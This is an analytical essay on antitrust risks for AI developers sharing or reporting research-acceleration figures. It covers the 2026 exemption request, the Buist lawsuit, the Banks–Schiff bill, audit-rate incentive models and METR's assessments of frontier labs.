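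The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026, but had released no draft when the law-firm alert *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* appeared. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and seem not to have published a replacement since. Withdrawing the old guidelines did not change the law, but companies lost a document their lawyers could cite.

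### Who receives the figure

If a law makes each developer send its figures to a regulator, the developers have not agreed on anything by complying. They can still make an agreement about whatever the law leaves them free to decide. For example, a law might require each developer to report an acceleration figure but let it choose its own baseline. If five developers met and agreed to use the baseline that gives the lowest figure, they could not defend that agreement by saying the law required it.

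It is much riskier for developers to send the figures to one another. An acceleration figure helps rivals estimate how soon a developer's next model will arrive and how urgently they need to respond. I expect the European Commission would treat it as commercially sensitive, particularly if it were a forecast for next year. This is an inference, because no guideline or ruling mentions such figures.

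Sharing the figures through a trade body doesn't remove the risk. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If it collected the figures and sent every member a full list, the members would learn as much as if they had sent them to each other directly. An average would reveal less, but with five developers, each could still work out the average of the other four. In the earlier example, where the five reports average 2.7, the developer that reported 1.5 could calculate that its rivals averaged 3.0.

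American health-care companies had a safe harbour for such averages until officials withdrew it in 2023. At least five firms had to contribute, no firm could account for more than 25% of a statistic, and the data had to be more than three months old. Companies in other industries often followed the same limits. An average for five developers would have met them only if no developer accounted for more than 25% of it.

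A regulator could also publish the figures by name. Developers would be free to read them and respond, as Danish concrete makers were when their competition authority published what each plant charged. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice refused to infer collusion from similar prices that producers had announced in advance, because the market could explain the similarity. Developers could therefore use figures published by name to align their reports easily, with almost no legal risk.

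Developers would still have to be careful about what they said in public. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, after its chief executive told investors on a call how a price war with its only rival could end. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge even if nobody accepts. A developer's chief executive could face a similar case for telling investors that the company would report an acceleration figure below 2 as long as its rivals did the same.

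### The request for an exemption

The dispute in 2026 was about slowing AI development rather than reporting it. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' discussions, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

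The companies seem to have asked for more in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A waiver for conversations would let developers compare evidence about a risk, and this exemption would also let them decide together how to respond.

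The administration was hostile to the request. "Moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want to protect themselves from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, Huamani reports. The request also met opposition from outside the Republican Party. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, called it a ruse.

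An exemption alone would give the companies little protection from competitors, because if four slow down and a fifth doesn't, the fifth catches up. The suspicion makes more sense if the companies also win rules that bind everyone else, since those rules could be hardest on smaller developers. Ferguson complained about this combination.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they claim the four companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they prove), and have demanded a jury.

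The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. It describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). According to the plaintiffs, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other leaders' replies were the acceptance. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that OpenAI's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked for government support.

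The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Lehane's statement looks like the most useful evidence, because it describes contact between rivals. *Interstate Circuit* also helps the plaintiffs, since each company's leader replied to a proposal that plainly depended on the others. But the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, so several gaps remain:

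- **The terms.** The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* accepted specific restrictions. Agreeing in public that the industry should slow down does not settle by how much, from when, or who will check.
- **The subject of the talks.** Companies can work together for weeks on security tests without agreeing to delay a model. Altman said OpenAI would start "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean shared safety standards rather than a slower pace.
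- **Political speech.** US courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition. That protection probably covers much of the July statement and parts of the essay.
- **The loss.** Subscribers have to show that they received worse products than they would have without the agreement.

The plaintiffs would find it hard to prove the loss without evidence about the speed of research. METR's finding in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before would help the defence, though progress might have been faster still without an agreement. OpenAI's pause in training, which began two days after they filed, would help the plaintiffs only if they could connect it to a deal with the other companies.

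The case therefore gives a defendant some reason to report a higher acceleration figure, because a jury might take a low one as a sign that the alleged slowdown had worked. This would partly offset the defendant's reasons to understate the figure to a regulator, but only while the case lasts.

The court seems not to have ruled on the claim as of early December 2026. A motion to dismiss would test whether the public statements plausibly suggest an agreement. If the claim survived, the plaintiffs could demand the documents they now lack.

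### Do developers need protection?

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks developers have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he points to several existing routes that offer different amounts of protection and oversight. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that reduce competition.

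Advocates of legal protection say that companies avoid even useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of responding to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Several American developers say that Chinese labs do this to them on a large scale. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article comes from people who helped shape a bill on the subject, so it is not neutral, but Meserole's testimony is direct evidence of what companies avoid.

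Both remedies have been used before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and the following year Congress passed a law to protect such sharing. Developers can already ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months. Neither an opinion nor a policy statement would protect them from private lawsuits such as *Buist*, which four subscribers brought.

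The argument for relying on existing law is much stronger for sharing information than for agreeing to slow development. A joint limit on development directly reduces competition, while exchanging details of an attack need not. American courts are also reluctant to accept safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. A member of the Chamber's panel cited the case as a possible bar to weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

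The European Commission has also punished agreements to limit technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers might have a stronger argument that their agreement benefits the public, because they would be holding back something that might be dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back something that made their products safer. But Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development, and the developers would have to prove the benefits.

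### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on July 23, before Amodei's essay. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a version in the House. The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a way to share information about distillation and other threats. Google supports the bill, according to a release from Banks's office (2026). The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*).

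The text goes well beyond sharing information. It would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

1. Companies could exchange information or help one another with a listed security risk, if they did so in good faith and only for that purpose.
2. Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce a listed risk. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing first, but would not need its approval.

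The listed risks include AI that improves itself, or greatly helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of another listed harm, such as people losing control of it. Developers could therefore probably exchange some acceleration figures under the bill. A company that received them would need internal controls to limit their use for other purposes.

But the information-sharing exemption does not cover price or cost information. That might exclude the capital share of research spending, one of the measures Chan and colleagues favour for reports to governments, because a rival could use it to estimate a developer's costs.

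Companies would have to prove that they met the conditions. The purpose test is strict, since no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct could serve another purpose. Developers would fail it if they met to agree on a flattering figure, but the case would be harder to judge if they met to improve their measurements and chose a method that happened to produce flattering figures for all of them. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith.

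The bill would not change European law, which applies to an agreement made in California if the companies carry it out in Europe. A slowdown that was legal in the United States could still lead to a fine in Europe.

### An open slowdown and a hidden understatement

Suppose two developers both have a true research acceleration of 3.0. If they openly agree to slow down to 2.0 and report 2.0, the regulator's figures are correct. Officials can decide whether the slowdown makes anyone safer, and customers can sue if they think the agreement is a cartel. If the developers stay at 3.0 and quietly agree to report 2.0, the regulator is misinformed and the research is as risky as before.

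Competition law works better against open agreements because they are easier to detect. Even a secret agreement to mislead the regulator might not violate Section 1, which applies only to agreements that restrain trade. A plaintiff might struggle to show that customers were harmed because two developers received fewer inspections than they should have.

The EU has a closer precedent. In 2014 Italy's competition authority fined the drug companies Roche and Novartis about €180 million for exaggerating the risks of treating an eye disease with a cheap cancer drug, which protected sales of a much more expensive one. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that an agreement to give misleading information to regulators, doctors and the public could be illegal in itself. But the companies' plan was meant to steer patients towards one product, so a court might not extend the ruling to developers that only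 wanted to avoid scrutiny.

Laws against lying to the government are a more direct remedy. In the United States, it is a federal crime to knowingly give a federal agency false information that matters to its work, whether or not anyone else was involved. But a developer that picks the lowest of several defensible estimates has not clearly lied, and if its rivals do the same without contacting one another, they have not colluded either.

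A legal agreement to slow down could also make reports less reliable. A developer that secretly sped up would have a new reason to report a low figure, because it would want its rivals to believe it was keeping to the agreement. The other parties would have a strong interest in exposing it, which might give the regulator useful information.

The Banks–Schiff bill would make it hard for an AI regulator to track planned slowdowns. The Justice Department would have to keep notices of them from the public, and could use the notices only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Unless the developers told the AI regulator themselves, it could see several developers' acceleration figures fall at the same time and mistake a legal slowdown for coordinated misreporting.

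## How could a regulator compare developers without making coordination easier?

A regulator can change what developers gain by reporting the same thing, even though it can't stop them from guessing what their rivals report. That gain depends largely on how the regulator responds when one report differs from the rest.

### What should happen when a report stands out?

Suppose five developers have true research accelerations of 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.7 (invented numbers). If the regulator fined developers for exceeding their peers, the fastest could escape the fine by slowing its research or, much more easily, by reporting a lower figure.

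Praising the fastest developer, or regulating it more lightly, would encourage a race. Some developers would exaggerate their speed, and others would speed up in ways the regulator doesn't want. For example, if a project that used to take ten weeks now takes six, including one week for staff to review the AI's work, research is 1.67 times as fast as before. If the developer skips the review, the project takes five weeks and the figure rises to 2.0.

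Fining any developer that is far from the average, in either direction, looks more neutral, but it teaches developers to report the average. Suppose a developer faces two expected fines, in millions of dollars. One is the square of the distance between its report and its true figure, and the other is the square of the distance between its report and its peers' average. Each developer then does best by reporting the midpoint between its true figure and that average. When all five do this, each reports

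(4 × its true figure + 5 × the average of all five true figures) / 9

The fastest developer reports 3.3 instead of 3.7, and the slowest reports 2.8 instead of 2.5. The average is still correct, at 3.0, but the gaps the regulator was relying on have all shrunk by more than half. If the regulator had no way to discover the true figures, only the fine for being different would matter, and the developers could avoid it by all reporting the same number, whatever it was.

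It is safer for the regulator to respond first to an unusually low report with a question than with a fine, because honest developers will often stand out. Suppose the regulator questions any developer whose report falls below a threshold that an honest developer would miss only one time in 40. If the developers' errors are independent, it will question at least one honest developer in about 12% of years if reports are annual, and in about 40% if they are quarterly. Fining those developers would be unjust, but answering a question takes only a few days' work. Some explanations are also easy to check. For example, a pause in training leaves records.

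An official can also ask a developer which other estimates it calculated. If the developer deliberately leaves some out, it has clearly lied, which makes it harder to defend the omission as a choice of method.

If the answer is unconvincing, the regulator can send auditors. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year of work. At that rate, assessing all five developers would take fewer than three full-time staff. A compulsory audit would probably take longer, because the developer's lawyers could contest each request. Still, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, and with that much money the main difficulty would be finding qualified people rather than funding them.

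The regulator should fine a developer for what the auditors find, never for the gap between its figures and its peers' that prompted the audit. Audits also have to place little burden on honest developers. If an audit ties up senior researchers for weeks, developers will move their figures towards the average to avoid it, just as they would to avoid a fine for the gap.

### Who should see the figures?

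If the regulator publishes each developer's figure by name, outside researchers can look for mistakes and argue about methods. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case for openness. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra therefore worries that talk of outside verification and auditing is premature, and doubts that safety standards can develop while everyone relies on opaque judgement. Research acceleration also lacks standardised, verifiable claims and settled methods of measurement.

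But rivals would also read the figures and could use them to align their reports, much as Danish concrete makers seem to have used published prices to align their own.

Another risk of publishing the evidence behind a figure is that it might speed up everyone's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted it. According to METR, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

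In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

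Anthropic's reason is plausible. If a developer has found a way around a shortage of chips, publishing it would help other labs do the same, and every lab's true acceleration figure would rise. The reason is also convenient, because the redactions protect Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't judge how much of the evidence had to stay secret. A public body with legal powers could read the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

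The industry-wide aggregates that Chan and colleagues suggest would reveal less than named figures, but a developer can still subtract its own figure from the average:

rivals' average = (*n* × published average − own figure) / (*n* − 1)

Suppose five developers all understate their acceleration and report 1.5, so the published average is 1.5. If one of them starts reporting its true figure of 2.0, the average rises to 1.6. Each of the other four can calculate that its rivals now average 1.625, so it knows that one of them has stopped understating, but not which one. With four developers, the rivals' average would rise further, to 1.67. Two developers that shared their figures with each other could subtract both from the total and narrow down which rival had changed its report.

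The regulator could round the average to the nearest half, which would turn both 1.5 and 1.6 into 1.5. But then the public wouldn't notice if the industry sped up from 1.3 to 1.7.

A published aggregate can also reveal one developer's exact figure when the membership changes. If five developers average 2.7, and one leaves while the other four report the same figures and average 3.0, anyone can calculate that the departed developer had reported 5 × 2.7 − 4 × 3.0 = 1.5. A regulator that publishes averages would have to withhold them when a developer joins, leaves or files late.

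Delaying publication by a year or two would make the figures less useful to rivals, which would have replaced their models several times by then. Researchers could still test the old figures against whatever had become public since. But a warning about the speed of AI research would reach the public only after the research had advanced much further.

If developers file confidentially, only the regulator sees each one's figure. It can make every comparison it needs, and rivals learn the least. But outsiders can't correct the regulator's mistakes, and Cotra's objection to opaque judgement applies in full. Chan and colleagues suggest restricting some metrics to a small group, such as third-party auditors and key officials. Those auditors could check the regulator's work as well as the developers'. The regulator could also keep the current figures secret but publish its definitions, its method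 of comparison and the number of audits that found a false report, none of which would reveal to one developer what another had just filed.

Even if reports are confidential, the regulator's actions can reveal what they contain. If the regulator questions only developers that report unusually little acceleration, a developer that is questioned can infer that its rivals reported more. The regulator can obscure this by also questioning some developers at random.

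### Making a joint understatement unstable

In the invented reporting game with two developers, an honest report costs a developer $3 million in extra duties, and understating alone costs it $8 million on average. If both understate, it costs them nothing, because matching reports never trigger an audit.

If the regulator also audits each developer with probability *q*, whatever it reports, understating together costs each developer an average of 8*q* million dollars. This exceeds the $3 million cost of honesty when *q* is above 3/8, or 37.5%. At an audit rate of 40%, a joint understatement costs each developer an average of $3.2 million, and honesty is cheaper whatever the rival does.

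With five developers, a rate of 3/8 means about two audits a year, which would take about one full-time employee at the pace of METR's assessment. The regulator could do fewer audits if developers had to keep their records and each audit covered several years. If it picked one of the five at random each year and audited its last three annual reports, each report would have a 49% chance of being audited at least once.

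Detecting the understatement is harder. The $8 million could represent a fine of $16 million and an audit that catches an understatement half of the time. With the same fine, less reliable audits would have to be much more frequent:

| Chance that an audit detects the understatement | Average cost of an audit to a developer that understates | Random audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8 million | 37.5% |
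| 30% | $4.8 million | 62.5% |
| 20% | $3.2 million | 94% |
| 15% | $2.4 million | No rate is high enough |

Auditors would find it difficult to prove an understatement of 0.5 from the number alone, because even METR's estimate for Anthropic was less precise than that. They would do better to check whether the developer followed the required method. The developer's files should show whether it left out a model, reworded a survey or changed its baseline, even when nobody can establish its true figure.

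Mistaken findings are unfair, and they also weaken the deterrent. Suppose audits wrongly condemn 5% of honest developers, and the fine is again $16 million. An audit then costs an honest developer $0.8 million on average. This makes honesty less attractive, so the regulator has to raise the audit rate from 37.5% to about 42% to compensate.

If random audits deter every false report, the auditors will find nothing, and a legislature may cut the audit rate to save money. Once the rate drops below 3/8, the developers can again profit by understating together. A rate fixed in law would be harder to cut quietly than one the regulator chose each year.

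Random audits help keep developers' reports confidential. Suppose a developer that has understated its acceleration thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival reported honestly. If the regulator audits only when there is a gap between their reports, a developer that is audited can be certain its rival was honest. If the regulator also audits 40% of developers at random, an audit raises the developer's estimate only from 10% to about 22%.

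The regulator could instead reward a developer for being the only one to tell the truth, once an audit confirms that its rival understated. In a single round of the game, any reward above $3 million makes a joint understatement unstable, because it more than covers the cost of the extra duties. The regulator also pays the reward only if it exposes a false report, whereas random audits cost money every year.

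Developers that expect to meet every year may turn down a small reward to preserve the arrangement. In the earlier example, where they valued next year's money at 90% of this year's, the reward had to exceed $30 million. Secrecy reduces this amount. If the rival keeps understating for *D* rounds before it finds out, the honest developer can collect the reward *D* times, and each payment has to exceed only

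$3 million / (1 − 0.9^*D*)

This is about $16 million if the rival takes two rounds to find out, and about $9 million if it takes four. In practice the rival would probably suspect something sooner, because the regulator has to audit it before paying the reward.

A large reward creates a new way to cheat. When one developer is honest and the other understates, together they lose $3 million in duties and $8 million from the audit, a total of $11 million. If the reward is above $11 million, they can profit by taking turns reporting honestly. With a reward of $30 million, they would make $19 million a year together, at the regulator's expense.

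This is less of a problem with five developers if any gap between the lowest and highest reports triggers an audit. One honest report then exposes four false ones and costs the group $35 million in total, so a $31 million reward would give one developer a reason to report honestly without making the group richer overall.

The regulator would still have to find an acceptable reward to offer. Paying a rich company tens of millions of dollars for reporting accurately would be hard to defend. Excusing it from safety duties would be worse, because the honest developer in this game is one whose research is fast enough to need them. Chong and Huet also suggest discouraging collusion by making firms bid for the right to serve each market. A firm that could win its rival's market is less likely to cooperate with it. AI developers already compete for the same customers, so they have some of this incentive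 without an auction.

### Where could the true level come from?

Random audits help only if the auditor can measure something that the developers haven't all got wrong in the same way. The closest thing to an outside assessment of several developers is a pilot that METR ran in early 2026. METR (2025) had planned to assess each company as a whole, rather than model by model, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

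Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered February 16 to March 16. They each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before they answer. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was.

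METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but they had no right to approve it.

The companies had other kinds of influence. They could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

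The pilot therefore gave one assessor information about the pace of progress at four frontier developers, which is what a regulator would want to compare. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, which is understandable because the companies can refuse to work with it. A regulator with legal powers could collect the same material and make the comparison.

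The regulator would also have to keep developers from withdrawing without readers knowing. Suppose four developers have true acceleration figures of 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.3, which average 1.7. If the fastest withdraws before publication, the average falls to 1.5, and readers don't know that anyone has left.

METR's *Progress Report March* argues that assessing a company repeatedly is more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at release. This seems clearly right for research acceleration, because acceleration is a property of the company, and a developer can speed up for months before it releases anything.

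In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team closer access, similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, but that Anthropic can still require redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would matter even more to a regulator that wanted to use the same method at five companies.

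One good assessment would not be enough to correct every developer's figures. Suppose all five developers understate by the same amount, and both their reports and the outside assessments have typical random errors of 0.3. If the regulator assesses one developer and subtracts its report from the result, its estimate of the understatement has a typical error of about 0.42, which is nearly as large as the understatement of 0.5 it might be trying to detect. Assessing all five and averaging the results would reduce the error to about 0.19.

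If METR assessed every developer, a flaw in its method could bias all five results. If each developer hired a different evaluator, some of the gaps between results would come from the evaluators. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so a regulator could ask two evaluators to assess the same company separately and compare their results.

Public benchmarks don't depend on what developers choose to report, and they cost a regulator little. But outside testers can usually run them only on released models, so the results can miss a recent speed-up. They are therefore more useful for checking old reports than for judging new ones. If a developer reported 1.5 for 2026, and the models it later released showed that progress had run at 2.2, the regulator could ask why.

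Records of computing power are probably the hardest evidence to reinterpret. They could show how many chips a developer used for training models, for running experiments and for operating AI agents that do research. A regulator could then ask a developer why it reported no acceleration after tripling the chips it gave to research agents. Chan and colleagues think outside groups could start by estimating from public sources how developers divide their computing power.

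Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium to develop ways of verifying how companies use AI chips, and to coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. They also want intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring AI computing without the developers' help. These tools could confirm what a developer did with its chips, but not how much that sped up its research. Developers would probably insist on confidentiality, since Anthropic lists computing and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish.

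### A fixed threshold instead of a comparison

A regulator could avoid comparing developers altogether by setting a threshold, such as a twofold acceleration of research, and having an outside assessor decide whether each developer had passed it. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report against the company's own threshold.

This approach works even if there is only one developer. When no developer's treatment depends on a rival's report, developers gain nothing by matching their figures or by making a rival look dishonest. They could still agree on a measurement method that flatters them, but an assessor that made its own measurements could ignore it.

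A threshold also handles common shocks better than a comparison with peers when the aim is to limit risk. If bad weather raises every water company's costs, a regulator can fairly let them all charge more. But if new chips raise research acceleration from 1.5 to 3 at every lab, the danger grows while each developer still looks normal beside its peers. A regulator that tied safety duties to the comparison would not add any duties in response.

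The main weakness of a threshold is that applying it requires knowing the true level, which is the hardest thing to measure. This matters most when a developer is as close to the threshold as Anthropic was in August.

The regulator could reduce this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose duties begin when the assessor is no longer 95% sure that the true figure is below 2. If the typical error is 0.3, duties begin at an estimate of about 1.5. If the developer provides enough evidence to cut the error to 0.1, duties begin at about 1.84. Opening its records can therefore save the developer money, because duties begin at a lower estimate when the assessor is uncertain.

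An assessor can also judge the argument behind a developer's conclusion. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Comparing Anthropic's figure with its rivals' could not have revealed this weakness in the argument.

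But a fixed threshold relies heavily on the assessor, who may be wrong or may depend on the company's goodwill. Peers' figures provide a second check, though its value depends on whether the peers are honest, as a calculation with the earlier model shows. Suppose developers' true figures typically differ by 0.5 from the level the regulator expects and have a correlation of 0.8, and reports and outside assessments both have random errors of 0.3. The table gives the typical error in the regulator's estimate of one developer's true figure if the regulator ignores that developer's own report and assumes that the peers are honest.

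| | No peers' figures | Four honest peers | Four peers that all understate by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside assessment | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Outside assessment of the developer | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Honest reports from peers are very useful to a regulator that has no assessor, and slightly useful to a regulator that has one. If all the peers understate their research acceleration, a regulator with an assessor would do better to ignore their reports.

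A regulator could still use both methods, with the threshold and the outside assessment determining a developer's duties and the comparison helping to decide which developer to question or assess first. If the peers' reports were wrong, the regulator might visit developers in the wrong order, but each developer's duties would stay the same.
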